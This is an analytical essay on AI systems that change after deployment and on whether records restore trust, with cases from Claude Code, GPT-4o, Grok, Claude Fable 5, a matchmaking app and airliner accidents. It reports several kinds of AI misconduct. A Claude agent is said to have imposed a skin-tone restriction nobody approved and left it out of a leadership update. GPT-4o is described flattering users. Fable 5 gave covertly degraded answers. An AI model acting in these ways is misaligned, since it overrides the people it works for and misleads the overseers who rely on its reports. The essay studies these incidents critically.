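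*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm among Patients with Cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh and colleagues, 2023) examines a deployed model that identifies cancer patients who might benefit from an early conversation about the care they want if they become very ill. During the pandemic, the model identified markedly fewer high-risk patients, and the decline lasted. Patients were having fewer laboratory tests, so the model may have lacked some of the warning signs it normally used.

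The usual measure of overall accuracy barely moved. This can happen because that measure depends on the order of the scores, while an alert depends on whether a score passes the threshold. If every patient's score on the kidney model fell by 0.05, the order and the measured accuracy would stay the same. But a patient whose score fell from 0.64 to 0.59 would no longer trigger an alert under the original threshold of 0.60. Hospitals that monitor their models should therefore count alerts as well as errors.

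Hatherley distinguishes *conventional updating*, in which developers do little monitoring and wait for users or an occasional audit to report a problem, from *dynamic updating*, in which developers monitor performance continuously. The conventional approach suits faults that annoy people, such as the excess of sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan, but works badly for missing alerts, which users at the Boston hospital were less likely to report.

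Wright and colleagues, who investigated the Boston failures, also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction in the software that gives doctors alerts and reminders, and about two thirds said malfunctions occurred at least once a year. The sample is small, and officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to respond. The survey also could not capture malfunctions that nobody had discovered.

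Interviews help explain why clinicians might keep relying on a model that has drifted. In *Human–Machine Teaming Is Key to AI Adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians who used a machine-learning system for sepsis. The clinicians had come to trust it through their own experience and experts' endorsements, without needing to understand how it worked. This is a sensible way for busy people to judge a system, but the experience and endorsements concern the version that existed at the time. Clinicians have no reason to discount either unless someone tells them about an update.

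### What people say would earn their trust

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews, but most of their questions are about AI in general. The largest recent one is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as reliability monitoring, human oversight and independent verification.

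This result is weak support for audit trails, although monitoring and independent verification are close to what an audit trail provides. Asking people whether a safeguard would increase their trust, with no mention of cost, delay or extra reading, gives them little reason to say no. Respondents also aren't told what the monitoring finds, so someone who says it would make her more willing to trust a system may not have considered that it could reveal a fault.

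In the same survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said that they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said that AI had led them to make mistakes. People who want somebody to check AI systems evidently don't always check the output themselves, perhaps because they want an expert to check the system so that they don't have to. Both figures are based on what people reported, not on observation of their work.

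Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. Those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable. The survey can't establish which came first, because users who already felt vulnerable may think more about what the company could do.

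Software developers are a better comparison for operators, because they act on AI output every day and answer for the consequences. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, with more than 49,000 respondents, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, yet 84% used the tools or planned to. Stated distrust on this scale doesn't stop people from using a system, though it may make them check its work more carefully. A developer who tests every line and one who tests nothing could both have reported distrust. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of what developers accepted, changed and rejected, ideally from before and after an update.

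## Reports on AI systems that changed in use

One engineer had logs of Claude Code's work from early 2026, when its developer, the AI company Anthropic, was changing how it behaved. Claude Code is a program that reads, edits and runs code for software developers. Users complained for weeks that it had got worse, and on 23 April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It is unusual to have both a customer's logs and the developer's account of the same decline, and the two don't entirely match.

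### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around its models. The models' weights stayed the same.

| What changed | In effect, 2026 | Why Anthropic did it | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | To shorten long waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
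| A fault kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | To resume idle sessions faster | It was forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| An instruction told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | To make a wordy new model briefer | The quality of its code fell |

*Reasoning effort* sets how long the model works through a problem before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen.

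Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for earlier edits are available in later steps. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a fault made the software clear it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software also cleared the reasoning behind the current task. Anthropic believes the fault also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because its servers could no longer reuse their stored copy of the conversation.

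Only the lower default and the deletion fault overlapped, for twelve days. Even then, they affected different people. On 30 March, a programmer who had chosen high effort by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing. A colleague who had kept the default and came back from a long lunch would have had a model that reasoned less and then lost most of its reasoning. Each might have thought the other was imagining things. A company that called the same models directly from its own software had no problem at all, so the endpoint monitors that researchers use to detect silent updates would have found nothing either. (A log of the settings, instructions and conversation history sent with each request would have exposed all three changes.)

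### Why Anthropic's tests missed the decline

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its standard tests reproduced the problems.

The tests had shown that the lower default slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic judged the exchange worthwhile but later called it "the wrong tradeoff". A customer whose work consists of the hardest tasks can learn little from an average over most tasks.

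The deletion fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff who used the product every day. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, which testers seldom use. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

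It then tested its AI code reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. This is mildly encouraging, but a test on one known fault doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary use.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only when Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. No programmer could establish a drop of this size from four days of work. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, though fewer would be enough if both versions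 were tested on the same tasks.

### The change that came with a notice

Anthropic had announced the lower default. A dialog in Claude Code explained the reason for it, and a company spokesperson said the public changelog also listed it. The change therefore did not meet the definition of a silent update for anyone who read the dialog or the changelog.

Users still complained about the quality and a lack of openness. The Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made the change quietly and that many users thought the company had not highlighted it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had told users about the change and that Anthropic had made it in response to feedback about the tool using too many tokens.

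Both sides could be right. People dismiss pop-ups, and Anthropic's *Changelog* is a long technical list in which a fixed dialog-box crash gets the same kind of entry as any other change. After the first complaints, Anthropic added notices at start-up and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have preferred it. Others probably didn't connect an "effort" setting with the mistakes in their code, so a notice needs to include that explanation.

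The notice may even have slowed the diagnosis, because the company could attribute every complaint to the announced change, including those that the lower default could not explain. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set effort to the maximum and still got sloppy work. The deletion fault, which Anthropic found only in April, could have caused this.

### One customer's logs

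In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted a complaint about Claude on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that her team had studied months of logs and noticed a decline "starting in February". She concluded that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar reported that her evidence came from more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 *tool calls*, the model's individual actions, such as reading or editing a file.

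The logs seem to belong to the GitHub user benvanik rather than to Laurenzo. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), benvanik published an analysis with matching totals and described the data as his own. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the numbers may come largely from one man's work on four projects.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
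|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two measures describe the model's behaviour. At first it read widely before changing anything, but later it often edited files it hadn't looked at. Interruptions measure reliance, because each one is an operator stopping the system to overrule it. They reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last days of the log, about twelve times the original rate. benvanik also stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one at a time. The word "commit", which programmers use for saving a finished change, became 58% less frequent in his instructions to the model. Together, these findings show an operator withdrawing reliance from a system he thought had changed, in much more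 detail than any of the surveys or experiments.

It is much weaker as evidence of the cause. Claude, the system under suspicion, wrote the analysis and stated its explanations with great confidence. The baseline also has little data. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and almost 15,000 in the last, and the engineer had lost most of his January logs. The February logs may also be incomplete, since the analysis counts 5,608 prompts that month but only 1,498 requests to Anthropic's servers, and every prompt needs at least one request.

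The engineer had also changed how he worked, from running one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. A larger and more varied workload could lower the number of reads per edit without any change in the tool. He wrote a script to catch the model stopping early or making excuses, after seeing it do so. One of the most quoted figures is that this script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may mean only that the script wasn't running yet.

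### What Anthropic disputed and what it confirmed

The analysis attributed the change to a loss of reasoning. It estimated that the median length of the model's reasoning had dropped by 67% by late February, and noted that Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text from users in early March. Cherny replied that the analysis was probably based on a misreading of the data. According to Nolan's report, he said the company had not cut the model's reasoning and had only stopped displaying it in full.

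Two weeks later, Anthropic's own report confirmed much of the complaint. Claude Code had become worse for some users, partly because it reasoned less, first due to the lower default and then due to the deletion fault. The software developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, took the report as proof that the many complaints were based on real problems. Anthropic's report contains no evidence that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, although hiding it did stop customers from checking for themselves.

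The dates are harder to reconcile. Reads per edit in the engineer's log fell by about half, from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, but the first change on Anthropic's list came on 4 March. Either the log is misleading, for the reasons above, or something else changed in February.

One possible cause is *adaptive thinking*, which Anthropic had introduced early that month and which lets the model vary how much it reasons at each step. Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, examined five transcripts from another user who had set effort to high throughout. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning and suggested a setting that turns it off. One user said the setting made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts kept getting poor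 results. Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in the April report. Anthropic may have investigated it and ruled it out, but customers can't tell from the report.

Users had no single place to see what the company knew. To follow the matter, they would have had to read the changelog, a pop-up, a GitHub thread and a comment on a forum that most customers never visit. Another commenter asked Cherny why the GitHub complaint had been closed if he was now describing a possible fault. Someone else pointed out that he had written his second reply five hours after the first, with new data, so he may not have contradicted himself. His replies look more like an investigation in progress than a deception.

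### Accusations of secrecy

Many customers already suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power, because its sales had grown very fast and it had suffered outages. The company has denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand.

The engineer's logs give less support than the analysis suggested to the suspicion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. If it were, reasoning should have been longer outside American working hours, but after 8 March it was about 18% shorter. The analysis also argued that reasoning depended on load in the evenings, but one of its most striking late-night figures is based on 13 observations.

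Some users remained dissatisfied after Anthropic published its report. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) describes users who had cancelled subscriptions and others who felt the company had made them doubt their own judgement. One user was grateful for the report but did not believe that all the problems were over. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait for it "crummy". In its statement to Fortune, Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to the technical causes it had documented.

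Independent measurements from those weeks don't establish how bad the decline was. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality, but that figure depends on how the team combined defects, security issues and unfinished tasks. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 did poorly, introducing a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, but hardly worse than the older Opus 4.1, which did so in 51%.

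Anthropic promised several changes to its own practice:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that customers use.
- Every change to Claude Code's instructions will go through a broad set of tests for each model, and new tools will make such changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes that might trade away intelligence will get a longer trial and a gradual release.
- A dedicated account on X, with matching threads on GitHub, will explain product decisions.

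Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits. These are sensible responses to the faults it found, but the company does all the reviewing and auditing itself. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who made a simpler request, to be told whenever the instructions change. An account that explains decisions could announce those changes, but Anthropic didn't commit to that.

### Flattery from GPT-4o

A developer can also find a faulty update quickly without knowing which part of it caused the harm. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model began to flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

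OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the test results and the users. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early view was that together they may have caused the flattery.

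Hatherley's strict definition of update opacity predicts this difficulty. OpenAI had both versions of the model and all its own records, but could offer only a provisional reason for the difference. Customers didn't need a better explanation to be safe, because the company could restore the old model within a day or so.

The trial users preferred a version that deserved less trust, which shows the risk of judging updates by user approval. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release.

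### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to X users who had asked about other things. xAI said the next day that somebody had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and changed the bot's instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person.

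Instructions are ordinary text, so an engineer with access to their history can find an edit to them far more easily than the effect of a training signal. xAI then started publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, where anyone can compare versions. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

When xAI published Grok's instructions in May 2025, it gave outsiders more to read than any other company's remedy had, but this approach has two weaknesses. Readers can't confirm that the bot is running the published text, and other parts of the system can change while the text stays the same. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and xAI attributed them to an update that had been live for 16 hours in the software that fed the model. Publishing the instructions had not prevented another failure, although it gave outsiders a place to start investigating.

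### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions on several kinds of request. If someone asked about dangerous biology or cyberattacks, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 itself answered requests about building advanced AI models, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without any notice to the user.

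Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of the company's safety document, which describes interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness, for instance on systems for training large models. Complaints sometimes describe this as a secret switch to a lower model, but the switch to another model came later, as the remedy.

The restriction was public from the first day, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, so it was not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's test of public disclosure. The document described the policy, but individual answers carried no notice of whether it had affected them. A researcher who got a disappointing answer could not know whether the question was hard, the model was weak or Anthropic had interfered.

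Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. If one ordinary answer in twenty is poor, the limits would account for fewer than one poor answer in a hundred. Most customers who suspected that the limits had caused a poor answer would therefore almost always be wrong. Someone who builds AI models all day could be right most of the time, and many of the angriest critics did that kind of work.

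*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It warned that more harmless requests might set off the restriction once it was visible. These are fair reasons not to tell users everything, but they apply to the details of how a safeguard detects a request. Telling users that a safeguard has acted reveals less, and Anthropic already did this for biology and cyberattacks.

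Anthropic backed down within about a day of the release. Flagged requests would now go visibly to the older Opus 4.8, and customers' software would receive a reason for each refusal. An entry dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the original safeguard. A text copy of the revised card lists the edits, including the removal of a footnote about models with the earlier safeguard. Listing edits this way is good practice for a change record, as long as someone also keeps the old text.

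### Keeper and a restriction nobody approved

An AI system can also change a customer's product without changing itself. On 27 November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking app Keeper, accused Claude of secretly rewriting some of the app's code. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, an audit with one of Google's Gemini models had found rules that made Keeper ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. Kozloski said about 6.5% of members were affected.

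This timeline comes from engineers' session logs, workplace messages and code history. On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked for members' ethnicities to make the matching more accurate. About half an hour later, a Claude agent that reviewed other agents' work extended an existing restriction to cover skin tone. Two days later, Claude recorded that the restriction would stay unless the team lead approved a change, but left skin tone out of a short update meant for the company's leaders. That evening, it reportedly told an engineer that it was keeping members' skin-tone preferences.

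Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anybody's work. He attributed such reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has set itself during long tasks. His explanation fits the timeline, since a request for ethnic data could easily trigger a rule against discrimination. Even if he is right, the misleading update is just as serious for the people who relied on it.

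Most of this is known only from Kozloski's account. He published the code change and offered to show researchers the rest on a shared screen. He had released no logs for his further claim that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ, so that claim is poorly supported. The published change names Claude as co-author, so Keeper had an accurate record of the change for 38 days before anyone acted on it, probably because people were reading the summaries instead.

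By then some developers no longer trusted Claude. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* (2026) reports that Pietro Schirano, head of the design company MagicPath, built a tool that sends work meant for Claude to rival models because he believed that Claude sabotaged research. Arbus answered that Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research only during Fable 5's first two days, and complained that screenshots of the outdated safety document were circulating. Anthropic had quickly corrected that mistake and apologised, but still had to explain it more than five months later. Because the company had once hidden a restriction, later suspicions were harder to dismiss, even when they were mistaken.

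### How far a company's own report can be trusted

The five cases differ most in who held the useful record.

| Case | Useful record | Who could see it | Time to a public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Code, instructions and test results | Anthropic, while customers had the changelog and pop-up | About seven weeks after the first change |
| GPT-4o | Versions and test results | OpenAI | A week |
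| Grok, May 2025 | History of the instructions | xAI, and later the public in part | About a day |
| Claude Fable 5 | Safety document | Anyone who read it | None needed |
| Keeper | Code history and session logs | Keeper | 38 days |

No company published a measure of trust from before and after its explanation. Revenue is a poor substitute. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026, but most of that growth came before the report, and new customers can easily outnumber those who leave. Angry posts are also a poor measure, for the same reasons as in the study of Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. The best evidence here of lost reliance is Schirano's move to rival models and the engineer's interruptions, and nobody has shown that either man returned to his old habits.

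The explanations come from companies with a great deal to lose. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote the Claude Code report. It chose which causes to include, gave no number of affected users and did not name the evaluation on which scores fell by 3%. The report does not mention adaptive thinking or a complaint, which InfoQ found on Reddit, that Claude Code was passing tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku. No outsider examined the internal records.

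Some parts of a company's report on its own faults deserve more belief than others. Descriptions of embarrassing faults with exact dates are the more believable parts, because the company gains little by inventing them and customers could compare the dates with their own experience. Statements about motive, such as Anthropic's assurance that it never degrades its models on purpose, deserve less belief because they suit the company and outsiders cannot check them. The list of causes falls in between, because it may be accurate but incomplete.

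These reports also exist only because people complained loudly, so the cases can't show how often operators notice changes.

Customers with logs could test part of Anthropic's account. The engineer's data stop on 1 April, six days before the company restored the higher default and nine days before it fixed the deletion fault. If the lower default and the deletion fault caused most of his trouble, his reads per edit should have recovered by mid-April. Reads per edit still near 2 would mean that Anthropic's list of causes was incomplete.

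## Investigations in aviation

Anthropic investigated its own product when Claude Code got worse, whereas a government agency investigates serious airline accidents. The agency takes charge of the records, tests the parts and publishes its findings. Airliners carry recorders largely to support these investigations. Aviation is therefore a field where good records should restore trust, if they can do so anywhere.

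### What the recorders keep

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, dived twice over the Indian Ocean without any command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the problem to one of the aircraft's three *air data inertial reference units*, which send its speed, altitude and angle of flight to the other computers. The investigators had five main records to work with.

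| Record | What it kept | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recorder | The last two hours of cockpit sound | It continually erases older sound |
| Flight data recorder | About 1,100 measurements over 217 hours of flying | It did not log the computers' commands to move the nose up or down |
| Quick access recorder | About 250 measurements over seven flights | It sampled most of the units' data only once a second |
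| Post-flight report | Fault messages | It gave times to the nearest minute and listed a repeated message once |
| The faulty unit's own memory | A few routine entries | It held no fault messages from the flight |

The faulty unit's own log was the poorest record of its behaviour. Once the fault began, the unit stopped storing even its hourly temperature readings, while other computers on board, including the two healthy units, logged problems with its data. A log kept by the kidney alert itself could likewise fail when the alert does.

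Differences between the recorders were also useful. When the unit marked a measurement as invalid, the flight data recorder switched to a healthy unit, but for most measurements the quick access recorder did not. Wrong air data appeared on both recorders, but nearly all the wrong motion data appeared only on the quick access recorder. The ATSB could therefore tell that the unit had marked its motion data as invalid but had sent much of its wrong air data as valid.

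Some of the evidence survived by luck, because somebody cut the power to the voice recorder soon after the aircraft reached the terminal. If the power had stayed on, the recorder would have started to erase the first alarms about an hour later.

Access to these records depends on a person's job and on the timing. The airline's maintenance staff in Sydney could read fault messages during the flight. The law did not require quick access recorders, but airlines fitted them to monitor their aircraft and crews. After an accident, the country leading the investigation controls the recorders, and international rules limit the release of cockpit voice recordings. Pilots of other aircraft normally learn only from what the investigation produces, such as a report or a new procedure.

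According to maintenance logs, the same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, without causing a dive. The crew reported it, mechanics tested the unit and found nothing, and the aircraft went back into service. The airline's fault database did not record a unit's serial number unless mechanics removed it, so a pattern over several years would have been hard to find. The ATSB thought a better database could help identify bad units but would not have prevented the accident, because one odd event two years earlier gave no reason to investigate further.

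### Two dives over the Indian Ocean

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift, so the A330's flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle.

Each of the three units reported this angle from its own sensor. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which protects against one faulty unit. For this angle, they instead averaged the values from units 1 and 2, because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft and could both be wrong at once. They used all three values as a check. If the value from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good reading for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of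 the flight.

This left a gap at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when the computers accepted one new pair of readings without the usual comparison. ATSB reconstructed what happened at 12:42 local time:

1. Unit 1 reported an angle of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. The computers held the earlier value.
2. The false reading ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
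3. Unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees again just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged this with unit 2's correct reading: (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26 degrees.
4. Two separate protections against a high angle came on together. One moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The dive threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again, losing 400 feet.

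For the crew, this was an extreme automation surprise. They heard stall and overspeed warnings, which require opposite responses, and fault messages scrolled past faster than they could deal with them. The ATSB concluded that the messages would have made the crew less willing to trust the aircraft's systems. It also thought this loss of trust explained why they never went back to the second autopilot, which was working normally. The captain had first switched that autopilot off because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required it, so only the later decision not to use it is evidence of distrust. In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust had lost its functional specificity, because they distrusted every system. This made the captain's work harder, but he could not tell which systems were sound, and flying by hand let him respond faster to another dive.

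The maintenance staff could not solve this from the live records. About half an hour after the first dive, they told the crew that the fault messages all involved unit 1, but they recommended no action. Later they suggested switching off one of the flight-control computers, which changed nothing. The crew needed to switch off the air data part of unit 1, but they received no message to do so before the dives.

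### How the recordings exposed the software

Both recorders had false readings of the angle, including some on the flight data recorder at the moments when the dives began. The timing suggested a link between the false readings and the dives. However, the unit sent out the angle 16 times a second and the recorders sampled it once a second, so nobody could read the exact sequence of false values from the recordings.

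Airbus tested possible causes of the dives in the simulator its engineers had used to develop the aircraft. The pilots' recorded stick movements did not reproduce the first dive, but two false readings did, provided the second lasted about 0.4 seconds after the computers stopped holding the old value. Reproducing the second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four false readings.

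Airbus had varied the timing until the simulation matched, and having four readings to adjust made a chance match more likely. However, other evidence supports the result. Tests found no relevant fault in the flight-control computers, and the computers' fault messages were those the design would produce in this situation. Airbus was also testing its own product, but this is less of a worry because the result did not clear its software. French and American investigators also contributed to the inquiry.

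Airbus had introduced the weakness while fixing an earlier fault. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, the original software rejected the one correct sensor because the other two were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned that part of the software and added the 1.2-second hold. The redesign fixed the fault, but simulations, tests and a safety assessment did not reveal the new weakness. Europe's aviation regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at such a change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

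The ATSB established what Airbus had changed and why, but it could not determine exactly why the checks had missed the flaw, partly because limited information remained after nearly 20 years. A change record usually lists the tests that engineers ran. To learn from a failure, investigators also need to know which situations the engineers considered and dismissed.

### Was a partial explanation enough?

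Airbus gave crews a new procedure before redesigning anything. On 27 December 2008, less than 12 weeks after the accident, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The crew followed the procedure and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. The procedure removed the danger, although the aircraft might not have dived anyway. In 2006 the unit involved in the accident had sent false data for half an hour without causing a dive.

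ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus then made a permanent repair, redesigning the software so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled the units' other measurements and added the lesson to its guidance for designers, according to ATSB's *AO 2008 070 SI 04* (2011).

The investigators did not find out what triggered the unit's false readings. Many of these arose when its processor attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The investigators considered a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference as triggers, and found each unlikely. They could neither confirm nor rule out a strike by a high-energy particle from the atmosphere.

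ATSB looked for anything unusual about Qantas's aircraft, maintenance or routes but could not explain why all three known cases of the fault occurred on the airline's aircraft. The cases involved two different units, and the fault was not known to have occurred at any other time in 128 million hours of unit operation. The A330s of Qantas and its partner Jetstar had flown about 313,000 hours by the end of 2008. Each carried three units, so they accounted for less than 1% of the total unit hours. Other airlines may have had the fault without reporting it, since the manufacturers said that they would probably not hear of a case if ground tests found nothing. But Airbus searched the post-flight reports from a large share of its aircraft's flights and found no other cases.

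Even so, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the redesign gives airlines, crews and passengers good reason to believe that this kind of accident will not happen again. That conclusion is reasonable, because the new software prevents one unit's bad data from causing a dive, whatever made the data bad. It gives less assurance about other problems a corrupted unit might cause.

The ATSB also observed that one such dive in 28 million flight hours was within the certification limit for a hazardous failure, which is one in 10 million hours. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, so the true rate could have been twice the limit. The redesign is a much better reason for confidence than this statistic.

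ATSB did not measure whether anyone's confidence returned. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, has said in interviews and in his book *No Man's Land* (2019) that his did not fully recover. He returned to work after about eight months but was constantly alert for another failure, and he left the airline in 2016. He has argued that highly automated aircraft can fail in ways pilots cannot understand in time. As his account shows, explaining one fault may not resolve a broader worry about automation. But he had been through a traumatic event and went back to flying before ATSB published its final report, so his experience is weak evidence of how a complete explanation would affect other pilots.

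### A function the pilots had not heard of

Flight 72's pilots could not have known about the weakness in their software, because nobody did. Boeing, however, left a function it had added to the 737 MAX out of the pilots' manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to make the MAX handle like older 737s. It could push the nose down repeatedly based on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

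Indonesia's accident investigators found from Lion Air's flight data recorder that the left sensor had read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and that the nose kept trimming down after the pilots trimmed it up. The recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which the same thing had happened. That crew had regained control by cutting power to the motor that trims the tail. Their log entry mentioned neither this nor the continuous stall warning, and the investigators' final report in 2019 listed the omission as a contributing factor. The pilots who took off the next morning had no change record from Boeing and only a partial decision record from the previous crew.

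The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS was fragmented even within the certification process. Boeing's submissions did not present MCAS as one complete function, and separate FAA groups received only parts of the information, so it would have been hard for any of them to see how the whole function affected pilots. Accurate documents form a decision trail only if people can follow the links between them.

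Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Later that month, American Airlines pilots told Boeing representatives at a recorded meeting that they deserved to know what was on their aircraft. A Boeing executive answered that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information. This concern is fair, and Ferrario and Hatherley share it, proposing to disclose only changes that pass a threshold of relevance. But Boeing had a large say in whether MCAS counted as relevant, and it also wanted to limit pilot training.

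The notice warned pilots of the danger but left MCAS unrepaired, and it did not prevent the second crash. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the crew had cut the power to the trim motor, as the published procedure required, but could not trim the tail by hand. The recorded data indicate that the crew later restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately address the crew's performance.

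The Airbus and Boeing histories show fairly clearly that a record for investigators can't replace a change record for operators, because investigators open it after the event. It can supply the facts for a notice to everyone else, as it did before the Qantas flight of December 2008. A change record can't replace the investigators' record either. If Airbus had told every A330 pilot in 1993 about the 1.2-second hold, the notice would have been accurate but useless, because nobody knew that the hold hid a flaw. A notice would have been more useful to the MAX pilots, because Boeing knew that MCAS could move the tail without a command.

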